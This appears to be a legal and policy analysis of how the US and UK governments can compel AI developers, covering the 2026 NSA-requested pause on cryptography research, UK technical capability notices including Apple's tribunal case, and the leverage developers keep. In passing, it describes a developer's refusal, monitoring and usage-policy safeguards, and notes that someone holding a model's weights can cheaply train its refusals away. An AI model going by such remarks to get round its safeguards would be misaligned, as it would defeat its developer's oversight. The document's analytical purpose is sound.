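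The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that particular exports now need a license, without publishing a rule first. The letter must rest on one of the grounds in the regulations, such as a risk of military use. It does not automatically stop the company from talking about it. When the department sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter in August 2022 to restrict sales of its most advanced chips to China, Nvidia told its investors within days.

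The regulations generally don't cover information that a company makes public, so a developer might need a license to email the details of an attack to one researcher abroad but not to post them on its website. The rules on hacking tools also exempt technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure, which means sharing a flaw so that someone can fix it. The developer in the router example could therefore probably send the attack steps to a foreign manufacturer without a license.

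Officials once claimed broader power to restrict what researchers and developers could publish. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn a professional society of engineers that publishing cryptography papers might violate arms export law. The researchers presented their work anyway, and nobody prosecuted them. In the 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, that he needed a license to publish an encryption program. Several judges agreed with him that source code is a form of speech, and the government relaxed the rules before the courts settled the question.

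### The cryptography findings of 2026

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks its researchers found with Claude. One weakened a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use. The companies handled their later findings very differently.

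*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing body that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause. Anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Anthropic had been holding off on such work since October, that Google had nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had paused. The NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which describes a New York Times report.

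On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption immediately. Its notice, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), mentioned "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been briefed but could not give all the details yet.

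In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly reported them to the government, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. They did not announce a pause or mention a legal order. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which seems to be a polite objection to the NSA's request.

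None of these accounts cites a statute, regulation or executive order as the basis for the pause, and it is hard to find one that fits. A national security letter can obtain only customer records, and the Invention Secrecy Act would require a patent application. Officials could classify the NSA's analysis and forbid the people they had briefed from repeating it, but that would not stop Anthropic from running more tests. Export rules could restrict which foreigners received the results. The companies' silence about an order proves little, since a secret order could forbid them to mention it. But the anonymous sources, who were willing to reveal the pause, also called it a request.

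The companies had their own reasons to agree. Researchers who find a serious flaw often keep the details private until people can protect themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still moving their own systems to safer encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to choose who sees such work and when.

They also had reasons to fear refusing. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". The June 2026 executive order describes early government access to models as voluntary, so it is unclear what legal power officials used to reject one. A company waiting for the NSA's opinion of its next model would hesitate to refuse the agency's request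 about cryptography. Anthropic also knew from its dispute with the Pentagon that the administration was willing to punish a refusal. If officials used any of this as a threat, the request became an override, but nobody has reported that they did.

The NSA has since given the companies proposals for stricter rules, according to Geo News. Under these proposals, people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry would need security clearances, and the NSA would get a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The first look resembles a voluntary scheme from the early 1980s, in which cryptographers could send the NSA their papers before publication and were free to ignore its advice.

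The clearance proposal could change the law's effect without a new statute. If a company's cryptographers hold clearances and work in a team that the NSA directs, officials can more easily argue that the results belong to the government and are classified. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own work. Security expert Christopher Soghoian doubts that any of this would protect the country, because foreign AI companies could do the same research.

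The companies have not announced any limit on how the government may use what they reported. Until everyone has switched to safer encryption, the NSA could use the same findings to protect American systems and to read foreign messages.

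## Can the United Kingdom order a company to build access it does not have?

A British minister can order a company to build the technical means of carrying out surveillance warrants and to keep them working. The order, called a technical capability notice, is secret and can bind a company abroad. An AI developer with many British users could almost certainly receive one, and it could stop the developer from encrypting conversations in a way that even the developer cannot read. The minister probably could not use a notice to obtain safety findings, though a less familiar order under the same law might allow it. Apple has been fighting the power since early 2025, and no court has yet decided whether the government used it lawfully.

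### What a notice can require

When the FBI wanted Apple to write software for unlocking iPhones in 2016, it had to rely on a general law from 1789. The United Kingdom has a statute written for the purpose. Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the Secretary of State, in practice the home secretary, give a notice to a postal operator, a telecommunications operator, or anyone who plans to become one. The notice can impose only obligations that ministers have already listed in regulations. Under the Act, these can include duties to:

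- provide particular facilities or services;
- do things with equipment that the company owns or operates;
- remove "electronic protection", which mainly means encryption, that the company or someone acting for it has applied;
- meet requirements about the security of its services;
- handle or disclose information in a particular way.

Under the Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), a company does not have to break encryption that somebody else applied, so a chatbot company would not have to crack a file that a user had locked before uploading it. The duty to remove encryption also applies only where compliance is "reasonably practicable", which depends on the company. Under the code, a company with fewer than 10,000 users will not have to build the means for interception or hacking, although it may still have to help with a particular warrant.

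### Who has to agree

The home secretary can give a notice only if she considers it necessary to ensure that a company can give the help a warrant might require, and considers the burden proportionate to that aim. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act also requires her to consult the company first. She must take into account the likely benefits, the number of users, and the cost and technical feasibility, including specifically those of any decryption. In practice, according to the code, informal talks start long before she gives a notice, and intelligence staff take part.

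The notice then needs approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality under the principles of judicial review, which generally means asking whether the minister reached them lawfully and rationally. The section does not give the company a right to address the commissioner at this stage. If the commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial commissioners, to decide instead.

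A company that objects can refer the notice back to the home secretary. A Technical Advisory Board then considers the technical requirements and the cost to the company, and a judicial commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. Both must let the company put its case. The home secretary can then revoke the notice, but needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to confirm or change it. The company does not have to comply with the disputed part during the review. If it loses, it can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance and sits partly in secret.

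The company and its staff may not reveal that a notice exists or what it contains without the home secretary's permission. Part 9 does not set a fine or prison sentence for breaking this rule or for ignoring the notice. The home secretary enforces both duties by asking a court for an injunction, and a company that defied the injunction would risk punishment for contempt.

A notice can require work outside the United Kingdom, but the home secretary can sue a company abroad to enforce it only if the notice relates to interception warrants or to demands for communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and how. This excludes notices that relate to warrants for "equipment interference", the Act's term for hacking. An American developer that received a notice to help British agencies hack devices would have a legal duty to comply, but a British court could not order it to do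 so under this section. Even where a court can make an order, officials may struggle to enforce it against a company with no British offices or assets.

### What Parliament added in 2024

Parliament extended the Act in 2024 to more companies abroad. A company now counts as a telecommunications operator if it controls a system outside the country that someone else uses to serve people in the United Kingdom. The amendments also made notices expire after two years unless the home secretary renews them with a commissioner's approval.

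The home secretary can now also require a company to report planned changes to its products before making them, by issuing a notification notice. Only companies that have helped with a warrant or another demand under the Act can receive one. Ministers define in regulations which changes they can ask about, and a minister presented the first such regulations in June 2025, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. The home secretary must consult the company and find the notice necessary and proportionate, but does not need a judicial commissioner's approval.

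A notification notice does not let the government forbid a change, but together with a technical capability notice it comes close to a veto, at least until any review ends. Before 2024, a company could refer a technical capability notice back and launch stronger encryption during the review. Now, while the company is challenging the notice, it may not make any change to the services concerned that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. The home secretary can therefore learn of planned encryption through a notification notice and respond with a technical capability notice. The company then can't launch the encryption during a review, and can't launch it if it accepts the technical capability notice either, because that notice will presumably forbid it.

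### Whether an AI developer is a telecommunications operator

The British definition of a telecommunications operator is much broader than the American definitions that determine who can receive a Section 702 directive. It covers anyone who offers people in the United Kingdom a service for using a telecommunication system, including the internet. A service also qualifies if it helps people create, manage or store communications that may travel over such a system. The code calls the wording "intentionally broad" and lists web-based email, messaging apps and cloud services as examples.

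ChatGPT and Claude carry users' prompts over the internet and store the conversations. A chatbot company could not successfully argue in the United Kingdom that it is only a party to the conversation, because the Act's definition of a communication includes signals "between a person and a thing". A developer that sells access to its model through other companies' apps is probably covered too, because the 2024 amendment applies to whoever controls the system behind a British service.

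The code adds that websites and apps are covered only to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service. A developer could therefore accept that its chatbot is covered but argue that its training runs and safety tests are not. A developer that only publishes weights has an even better argument, as it does under American law.

Most chatbot companies store their users' conversations in a form they can read. A notice might make such a company set up a faster or more secure way of answering warrants, but the company would not need to create access. A notice would matter far more to a developer that wanted to offer chats only the user could unlock. Developers have their own reason to be careful about offering such chats, because they check conversations for misuse. The developer in the router example could not have attached the logs of a dozen customers if it had been unable to read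 them.

### The warrant that has to follow

A technical capability notice creates an ability, but officials still need separate legal authority to use it. A company that complies with a notice about encryption keeps the means to decrypt data, but waits for a warrant or another authorisation before doing so. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a statement in which a government spokesperson said that officials never have direct access to a company's systems or data.

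A notice does not by itself permit access to anyone's data, but some critics describe it as if it did. The *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* from FIPR, a British think tank on information policy, describes the notice to Apple as permitting "bulk access" to the data of all users. The company does, however, have to design the service so that it could unlock any account, since it cannot know whom a future warrant will name. The Act also allows notices in support of bulk warrants, which do not have to name individual targets, although the notice to Apple reportedly concerned targeted warrants.

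If one of the dozen customers who found the router trick lived in Manchester, British police or intelligence officers could seek a warrant for his conversations. The words on the report's cover would not restrict them, just as they would not restrict a Section 702 directive.

### Whether a notice could reach safety findings

A technical capability notice is meant to ensure that a company can help with warrants and similar demands, which authorise officials to obtain communications and data or to hack equipment. A report on a model's dangerous abilities seldom helps with any of these. The Act's mention of duties to disclose "any information" does not create a general power to demand documents, because ministers may include such a duty in regulations only if it is reasonable for securing help with warrants.

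The router report is a harder case because it contains working attack code. Suppose an agency had a warrant to hack a criminal group that used the same make of router. It could argue that the attack steps would help it carry out the warrant, and that a developer whose models regularly find such flaws should keep a way to supply them. This would require a very broad reading of the Act, since the developer does not run the routers or provide a service to the group. The notice would also concern hacking, and the home secretary cannot enforce that kind of notice against a company abroad.

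A national security notice under section 252 of the same Act is a more plausible route. It can require a telecommunications operator to take any "specified steps" that the home secretary considers necessary in the interests of national security. These can include providing services or facilities that help an intelligence service work "more securely or more effectively". GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, would have the same two interests in the router steps. The developer could not refuse by citing its promises to others, because the Act treats whatever the notice requires as lawful for all purposes.

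The developer's best argument is that Parliament gave this power over companies only in their role as telecommunications operators, and that safety research has nothing to do with running a telecommunications service. It might also argue that it is not "in the United Kingdom", as section 252 requires, though this would be hard to argue for a developer with a large London office. Nobody has publicly reported such a notice to an AI developer, but the same secrecy rule would stop a developer from reporting one.

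| | Technical capability notice | Notification notice | National security notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must do | Keep the means to carry out warrants | Report planned changes in advance | Take steps the minister considers necessary for national security |
| Who can receive it | Operators with a link to the UK, including those abroad | Operators that have already helped with a demand under the Act | Operators in the UK |
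| Judicial commissioner's approval | Required | Not required | Required |
| Safety findings | Probably out of reach | Out of reach, except for details of a planned change | Possibly within reach |

Developers have voluntarily let the British government learn about their models through testing by its AI Security Institute. Officials would put that cooperation at risk if they used section 252 to demand findings.

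### Apple's first notice

Apple's iCloud service stores backups, photos and other files online. Under the standard setting, Apple holds the encryption keys, so it can unlock the files when it receives a warrant. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys for most of this data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even under a court order.

On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, had served Apple with a technical capability notice in January. According to the report, the notice demanded the ability to view fully encrypted material from users anywhere in the world. Later in February, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in the United Kingdom. New users could no longer turn it on, and Apple said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off.

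Martin thinks Apple "effectively complied" for British users by withdrawing the setting, since it could again unlock their files. But Apple kept offering the setting everywhere else, so it had not met the worldwide demand the Post described. The rule against making changes during a review would not have prevented the withdrawal, because weaker encryption makes a company more able to help with warrants.

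### The fight over a secret hearing

Apple took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Office asked the judges to conceal the names of the parties and the existence of the case. When the judges decided to list a hearing without naming anyone, the Home Office asked them to remove it from the public list. They refused, because a hearing that nobody knew about would be "a truly extraordinary step".

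On April 7, 2025, the tribunal ruled that the public could know that Apple was suing the home secretary over her power to issue these notices. The judges wrote in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) that they had to accept her view of the danger to national security unless it was irrational or legally flawed. The Home Office lost even though this test strongly favoured it. The judges gave their detailed reasons only to the parties and did not confirm that Apple had received a notice.

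Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, filed their own complaint together with two individuals the day before the hearing in March. They object to Apple's notice and also dispute whether the government may issue notices of this kind at all, according to *Liberty and Privacy International complaint against Government’s ‘backdoor’ access to Apple data* (2025), published by Leigh Day, the law firm that represents them.

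In July 2025 the tribunal told the Home Office to agree a set of "assumed facts" with Apple for a seven-day hearing in early 2026, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. It refused to let WhatsApp join the case. Assumed facts let judges hear legal arguments in public without revealing whether the facts are true. The two sides argue about what the law would allow if those facts were true, and the judges then apply their answer to the real facts in a closed hearing. The tribunal had used this method after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked details of British surveillance in 2013.

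The assumed facts appeared in a tribunal document in late August. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reported that the supposed notice covered iCloud users worldwide, not only those who had turned on Advanced Data Protection, and required Apple to "remove electronic protection where practicable". Bernard Keenan, a surveillance law specialist at University College London, said this made it "pretty easy to infer the terms of the order". His inference is probably right, but the Home Office had not admitted any of the assumed facts.

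### American pressure and a narrower notice

American officials objected from the start, mainly because the notice would cover Americans' data. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that such a demand would be a "clear and egregious violation" of Americans' privacy. Donald Trump told The Spectator that the demand was like something "you hear about with China". In July, a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office would have to back down. On August 19, Gabbard announced that the United Kingdom had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' encrypted data.

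The Financial Times reported that the Home Office issued a second notice the next month, this time covering only British users' data. Two senior British figures told the newspaper that the US government was no longer pressing the UK to withdraw the order. American pressure seems to have protected Americans without ending the demand for British users' data.

It is unclear how Apple would distinguish British users from everyone else. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* asks what would happen to an American living in London or a British citizen living in the United States. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International said the new order "may be just as big a threat" to security worldwide as the old one. Her worry makes sense if Apple has to build a new way into the encrypted service, because a thief who found it might also use it to break into accounts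 outside Britain. It is less convincing if Apple can comply by withholding the encryption setting from British users.

The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances". Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, infer that the government had either withdrawn and reissued the first notice or changed it substantially. The Act lets the home secretary revoke a notice and later give the same company another one. Apple's case ended without a ruling on whether the first notice was lawful, and the hearing planned for early 2026 did not take place. Privacy International and Liberty continued their complaint and amended it in February 2026.

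Apple filed a second claim in July 2026. The public learned of it in early August, after the tribunal notified the two campaign groups. Liberty (2026) welcomed it as part of a case with "far-reaching implications" for privacy, although neither group knew what Apple was arguing.

### The tribunal confirms the notice

The tribunal held a hearing on September 17, 2026, mainly about whether the government could still refuse to confirm or deny that Apple had received a notice. Shortly before the hearing, two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote to the judges. They said the British government had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. By their account, the British government was deciding which US officials Apple could talk to about a threat to its American customers.

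On November 19 the tribunal confirmed that the home secretary "has given Apple a technical capability notice". Keenan and Basri write that this was the first time a court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

The government's evidence was thin. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) reports that the government's witness said ministers and officials had consistently neither confirmed nor denied the notice. The witness also said that an investigation into the newspaper stories had found no government source, but gave no details of it. The Home Office produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 ruling had done any harm.

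The judges inferred that officials had authorised the press briefings. Crane (2026), writing for a barristers' chambers with members on both sides of the case, explains in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* that the judges also counted the permission to brief American officials as a departure from the policy of silence. They thought that anyone with a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice, and that confirming it would therefore tell an enemy nothing useful.

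This may not help the next company much, because Apple's notice leaked within weeks and the US president discussed it in an interview. A developer whose notice stayed secret would have no press reports to cite, and the judges would start from the home secretary's view of the risk.

The tribunal did not publish the notice. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the judges agreed revealing its full contents would damage national security and postponed deciding which details could be published. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), recorded that a trial in December 2026 had become impractical and that the parties were aiming for the first half of 2027. In late November, new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, and Apple had not set a date for existing users to turn it off.

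### Is the notice lawful?

The government argues that the notice preserves an existing ability rather than creating a new one. Its spokesperson said Apple had lawfully helped police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". A judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and the government sees no reason to treat online storage differently. Computer Weekly expected the government's lawyers to add that a commissioner had approved the notice and that officials need a further warrant for each target.

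There is also a good practical argument for this approach. FIPR points out that police can already hack individual suspects' devices, as they did with users of the encrypted phone network EncroChat. But hacking depends on flaws the manufacturer has not fixed. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* describes a 2018 essay in which two senior GCHQ specialists noted that relying on unfixed flaws conflicts with demands for governments to disclose every flaw they find. An agency that can get files from Apple with a warrant has less reason to keep a router flaw secret.

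Apple first questions whether the government can use the Act's powers to regulate the security or privacy services a company offers. The government has a decent answer, since the Act expressly mentions removing encryption and duties about the security of a service. Apple can reply that Parliament meant encryption a company is able to remove. With Advanced Data Protection turned on, Apple does not have the keys, so removing the protection is not practicable. The government would probably answer that Apple could practicably offer a version in which it kept the keys.

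That disagreement matters to AI developers. If Apple is right, a developer could design a chatbot whose conversations it cannot read, and a warrant served on the company would not reach them, as long as the design was in place before a notice took effect. If the government is right, the home secretary could order the developer to keep a key.

Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires. The main precedent is *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), which concerned a Russian order to the messaging service Telegram. The European Court of Human Rights found that an order that would weaken encryption for all users interfered disproportionately with private life. British judges must take this ruling into account but need not always follow it. The Home Office can point to safeguards that the Russian system lacked, including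 independent approval of both notices and warrants.

Privacy International and Liberty object to the system's secrecy as well as its effect on encryption. Users cannot challenge a notice they don't know about, and legislators cannot judge a power without knowing how often ministers use it. Apple and Google told American lawmakers in March 2025 that they could not say whether they had received notices. Other companies may have complied secretly.

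FIPR makes the critics' strongest technical point, that a company able to unlock any account becomes the weakest part of the system. Criminals can blackmail its staff, and other governments, which British safeguards do not bind, can serve it with legal orders for the same data. The British government can fairly reply that Apple already runs this risk with every iCloud account on the standard setting, but those users did not choose the setting meant to protect them from it.

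### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

A 2018 Australian law, usually called the Assistance and Access Act, gives the government a similar power, but with a limit that the British Act lacks. The attorney general can issue a technical capability notice, with the communications minister's approval, to almost any company that provides an electronic service to people in Australia, which would include a chatbot developer. The notice may not require the company to build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or other protection, or stop it from fixing one. The law defines this as a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology", and the ban expressly covers building a new ability to decrypt. Officials can still ask for a weakness aimed at a particular person's device or account, unless it is likely to endanger the security of other people's information. The law does not define how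 large a "class of technology" has to be, so a government could argue that a change to one product is too narrow to count. Even so, an order to rebuild Advanced Data Protection so that Apple could unlock every user's files would probably be unlawful in Australia. A company that receives a proposed notice can also ask for a technical expert and a retired senior judge to assess whether it would break the ban.

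## What leverage does a developer keep?

A developer protects information best by never collecting it or handing it over, and controls a model best by running it on its own servers. These precautions can work even against misuse the developer never hears about. Refusing to supply a government, suing it or going to the press can delay or embarrass it, but the Pentagon replaced Claude less than eight months after deciding to.

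| Source of leverage | Most useful against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Not holding the information | Demands for existing records | Officials make the developer start keeping it |
| Running the model itself | Forbidden uses of the model | The customer insists on a copy inside a classified network |
| Withdrawing, or not sharing | Requests for something new | The government already has a copy or can compel supply |
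| Going to court | Punishment, and demands that wait for a judge | The information is already out |
| Being hard to replace | Hard bargaining | A rival accepts the terms |
| Publicity and allies | Demands the developer may talk about | A nondisclosure order applies |
| Moving abroad | Orders that depend on a local office | The new country has similar powers |

### Information the developer does not have

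In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed the makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for records about two phone numbers. One number had no account. For the other, the company could supply only the time the user had signed up and the date of the last connection, because it kept nothing else. A chatbot company that deleted conversations after a few days would have more to hand over, but it could not supply a customer's chats from months earlier.

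Keeping data only briefly doesn't protect it if someone orders the company to stop deleting. In May 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI told the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including those users had deleted themselves. The duty to save new conversations lasted until late September. In criminal cases, investigators can make a company preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, before they have a warrant. A Section 702 directive can also require copies of a target's conversations as they happen. Deletion also has to be routine, because a developer that wipes its logs after hearing of an investigation risks prosecution for obstruction.

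Developers also have their own reasons to keep conversations. They search them for misuse, and some train new models on them. In 2025 Anthropic extended storage to as long as five years for users who agreed to let it train on their chats.

Encryption is harder for a chatbot than for a messaging app, because the model has to work on readable text. The nearest equivalent is to run the model inside sealed hardware that even the operator cannot inspect. Apple has done this since 2024 for AI requests that are too large for a phone. It publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it, which would make it difficult to change secretly. But Apple still writes the software, so the British government might use a technical capability notice to order a different version. Apple responded to the notice about iCloud by withdrawing its strongest encryption from British users.

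A developer can also share a conclusion without the steps to reproduce it. In the router example, it could send the testing body the one-page conclusion and give the attack steps only to the router's manufacturer. If the testing body wanted to check the repair, the developer could run the attack against a patched router while officials watched. This is slower, and the officials must trust that the demonstration is honest.

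An agency with a strong AI model might need only to hear that a particular router has a flaw to find the steps itself. The NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model on its own systems and then began testing for flaws in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which relays a Financial Times report. Leaving out the steps therefore gives much more protection when a flaw is hard to rediscover than when any strong model could find it quickly.

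### Running the model on the developer's own servers

The ordinary commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests, software monitors for harmful use and sometimes intervenes, and customers agree to a usage policy. Anthropic could not enforce that policy on military systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

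A developer that hosts the model can see a forbidden use, refuse it and close the account. If it instead delivers the weights to a classified network, it keeps only the limits it trained into the model. Someone who holds the weights and has the skill to train them further can often remove refusals at modest cost, although a contract or the hosting arrangement may prevent it.

Hosting gives a developer no leverage over a customer that won't accept it. An intelligence service has good reason to refuse, since its questions would show the company whom it is watching. Before the February ultimatum, a senior administration official said it was unworkable for the military to have Claude unexpectedly block certain applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's supply chain ruling also makes it riskier for a supplier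 to have working controls. Hosting leaves the developer holding records that other officials can demand.

One compromise would keep the monitoring inside the classified network but send its results to someone other than the people it monitors. The monitoring tool in Claude Gov already scored prompts for risk. A contract could require that the highest scores go to the department's inspector general, an internal watchdog who is outside the chain of command and can read classified material. Anthropic would still see none of the results.

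A developer could also send staff with the model. The NSA was bringing in about six Anthropic engineers to help it use Mythos for intelligence work, according to a Financial Times report described in Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). Engineers on site may notice a use that the contract forbids. But they would presumably need security clearances, and then they could not tell uncleared managers at Anthropic what they had seen.

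### Withdrawing a product, or never sharing it

No American statute currently requires a developer to send its models to the government's testing body, so a developer can decline. Its position is weaker when it tries to take back something it has already handed over. Anthropic, for example, could not switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon was already running. Even an orderly exit can bring threats, as Trump's warning about the phase-out showed.

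An episode in June 2026 shows how losing access to a model can affect an agency, although the government caused the loss. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts then learned they would lose Mythos 5 too, which could disrupt part of the agency's work. It also cites one source who said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

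A government therefore still has a model when a developer stops supplying it, but that model becomes outdated. This matters because the best model changes every few months. The developer has more leverage over the next version than over the current one, and the Pentagon's lawyers said in the California case that new versions were their main concern.

A developer's refusal to share information fails when officials can compel it to, as the Defense Production Act may let them do. Withholding dangerous findings also harms others, because the testers who could warn hospitals or power companies don't hear about them.

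### Going to court

A lawsuit helps a developer most when the developer can withhold the information until a judge rules. National security letters, Section 702 directives and British technical capability notices all make this possible. But wilfully refusing a rated order under the Defense Production Act is a crime in itself, so a developer would probably comply under protest while it sued.

Complying under protest works tolerably for contract terms, because if a judge later rules that the Pentagon could not remove a usage policy, the policy applies again from then on. It works badly for information, because an analyst who has learned how an attack works will still know after the ruling. A court can forbid an agency to use what it has received, as the Massachusetts judge did with the tax addresses sent to immigration officers, but someone has to notice if the agency disobeys. A developer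 facing an urgent demand for attack steps could offer to file them with the court under seal until the judge decides. The government could object that it needs them immediately, and a judge might agree.

Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington, but the early California injunction still helped the company. The government appealed the injunction without seeking an emergency stay, and by late August had complied with it for more than five months. During that time, customers who might have left could cite the court order. The Washington court refused to suspend the ban, so delay there helped the Pentagon, which used the time to install other companies' models.

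### Being hard to replace

The best evidence that a government will tolerate limits comes from agencies that still needed Anthropic after the administration banned it. In mid-March 2026, while Claude was being used in operations in Iran, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. An expert quoted by Scientific American called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating".

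The NSA was using Mythos by April despite the ban, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026) that by June, civilian agencies were asking the White House for guidance so that they could use it too.

Anthropic may have obtained one of its two limits this way. The New York Times reported that the NSA was finalising a contract that barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" wording. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the agency was willing because intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos ran on older ones. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally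 approved the arrangement, and the White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the parties signed the contract.

If they did, it is the clearest case of a government accepting a purpose limit that it had punished a company for demanding. But the leverage came from a shortage, and the White House had already approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to congressional approval. The June export order also showed that the administration would let intelligence agencies lose access to a model they wanted when it had another reason to restrict the model.

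The Pentagon meanwhile moved to end its dependence on Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, as saying on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. He said the Pentagon's mistake had been relying on a single model, whoever made it. He also said that soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had an interest in making the replacements look good. An official who spoke anonymously told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to features those systems lacked, such as the ability to build agents, rather than to the models.

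The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). So being hard to replace gave Anthropic some months of continued use, and perhaps one good contract with another part of the same department.

Anthropic's rivals weakened its position from the beginning. Rozenshtein noted in February that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI for classified work as well, which left Anthropic isolated. If they had all refused the same two uses, the Pentagon could have turned only to weaker models that anyone can download. Developers cannot easily arrange this, because competitors that agree on the terms they will offer a customer may break antitrust law. A limit set by Congress or an industry-wide standard would not have that problem.

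### Publicity, staff and friendly governments

Anthropic's public statements angered the administration, but they also gave the company its best legal claim, that the government retaliated against it for its speech. A developer that refused the same terms in private, and then received the same designation, could not have made that claim. It would have had to rely on the procurement statutes and its right to a fair hearing.

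Publicity also brought allies. The D.C. Circuit docket lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic still lost there. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in October, 17 former officials from both parties told the court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Such support may help persuade the full court to take the case, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from removing Claude in the meantime.

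Staff can pressure their own employer more easily than they can pressure the government. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to identify objects in drone footage, according to Business Law Today. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI's employees had less success. In March 2026, Sam Altman told them about military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript obtained by CNBC and quoted in Techdirt's *Anthropic stories*. Employees have the most leverage over work that depends on them, such as retraining a model, because a company cannot easily carry out an order if the people who know how to do it resign.

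A foreign government can help a developer when a demand affects that government's citizens. American objections seem to have narrowed Britain's demand on Apple to British users, but they did not protect those users. An ally may also want the same access for itself. Axios reported that British officials had access to Mythos through their AI Security Institute.

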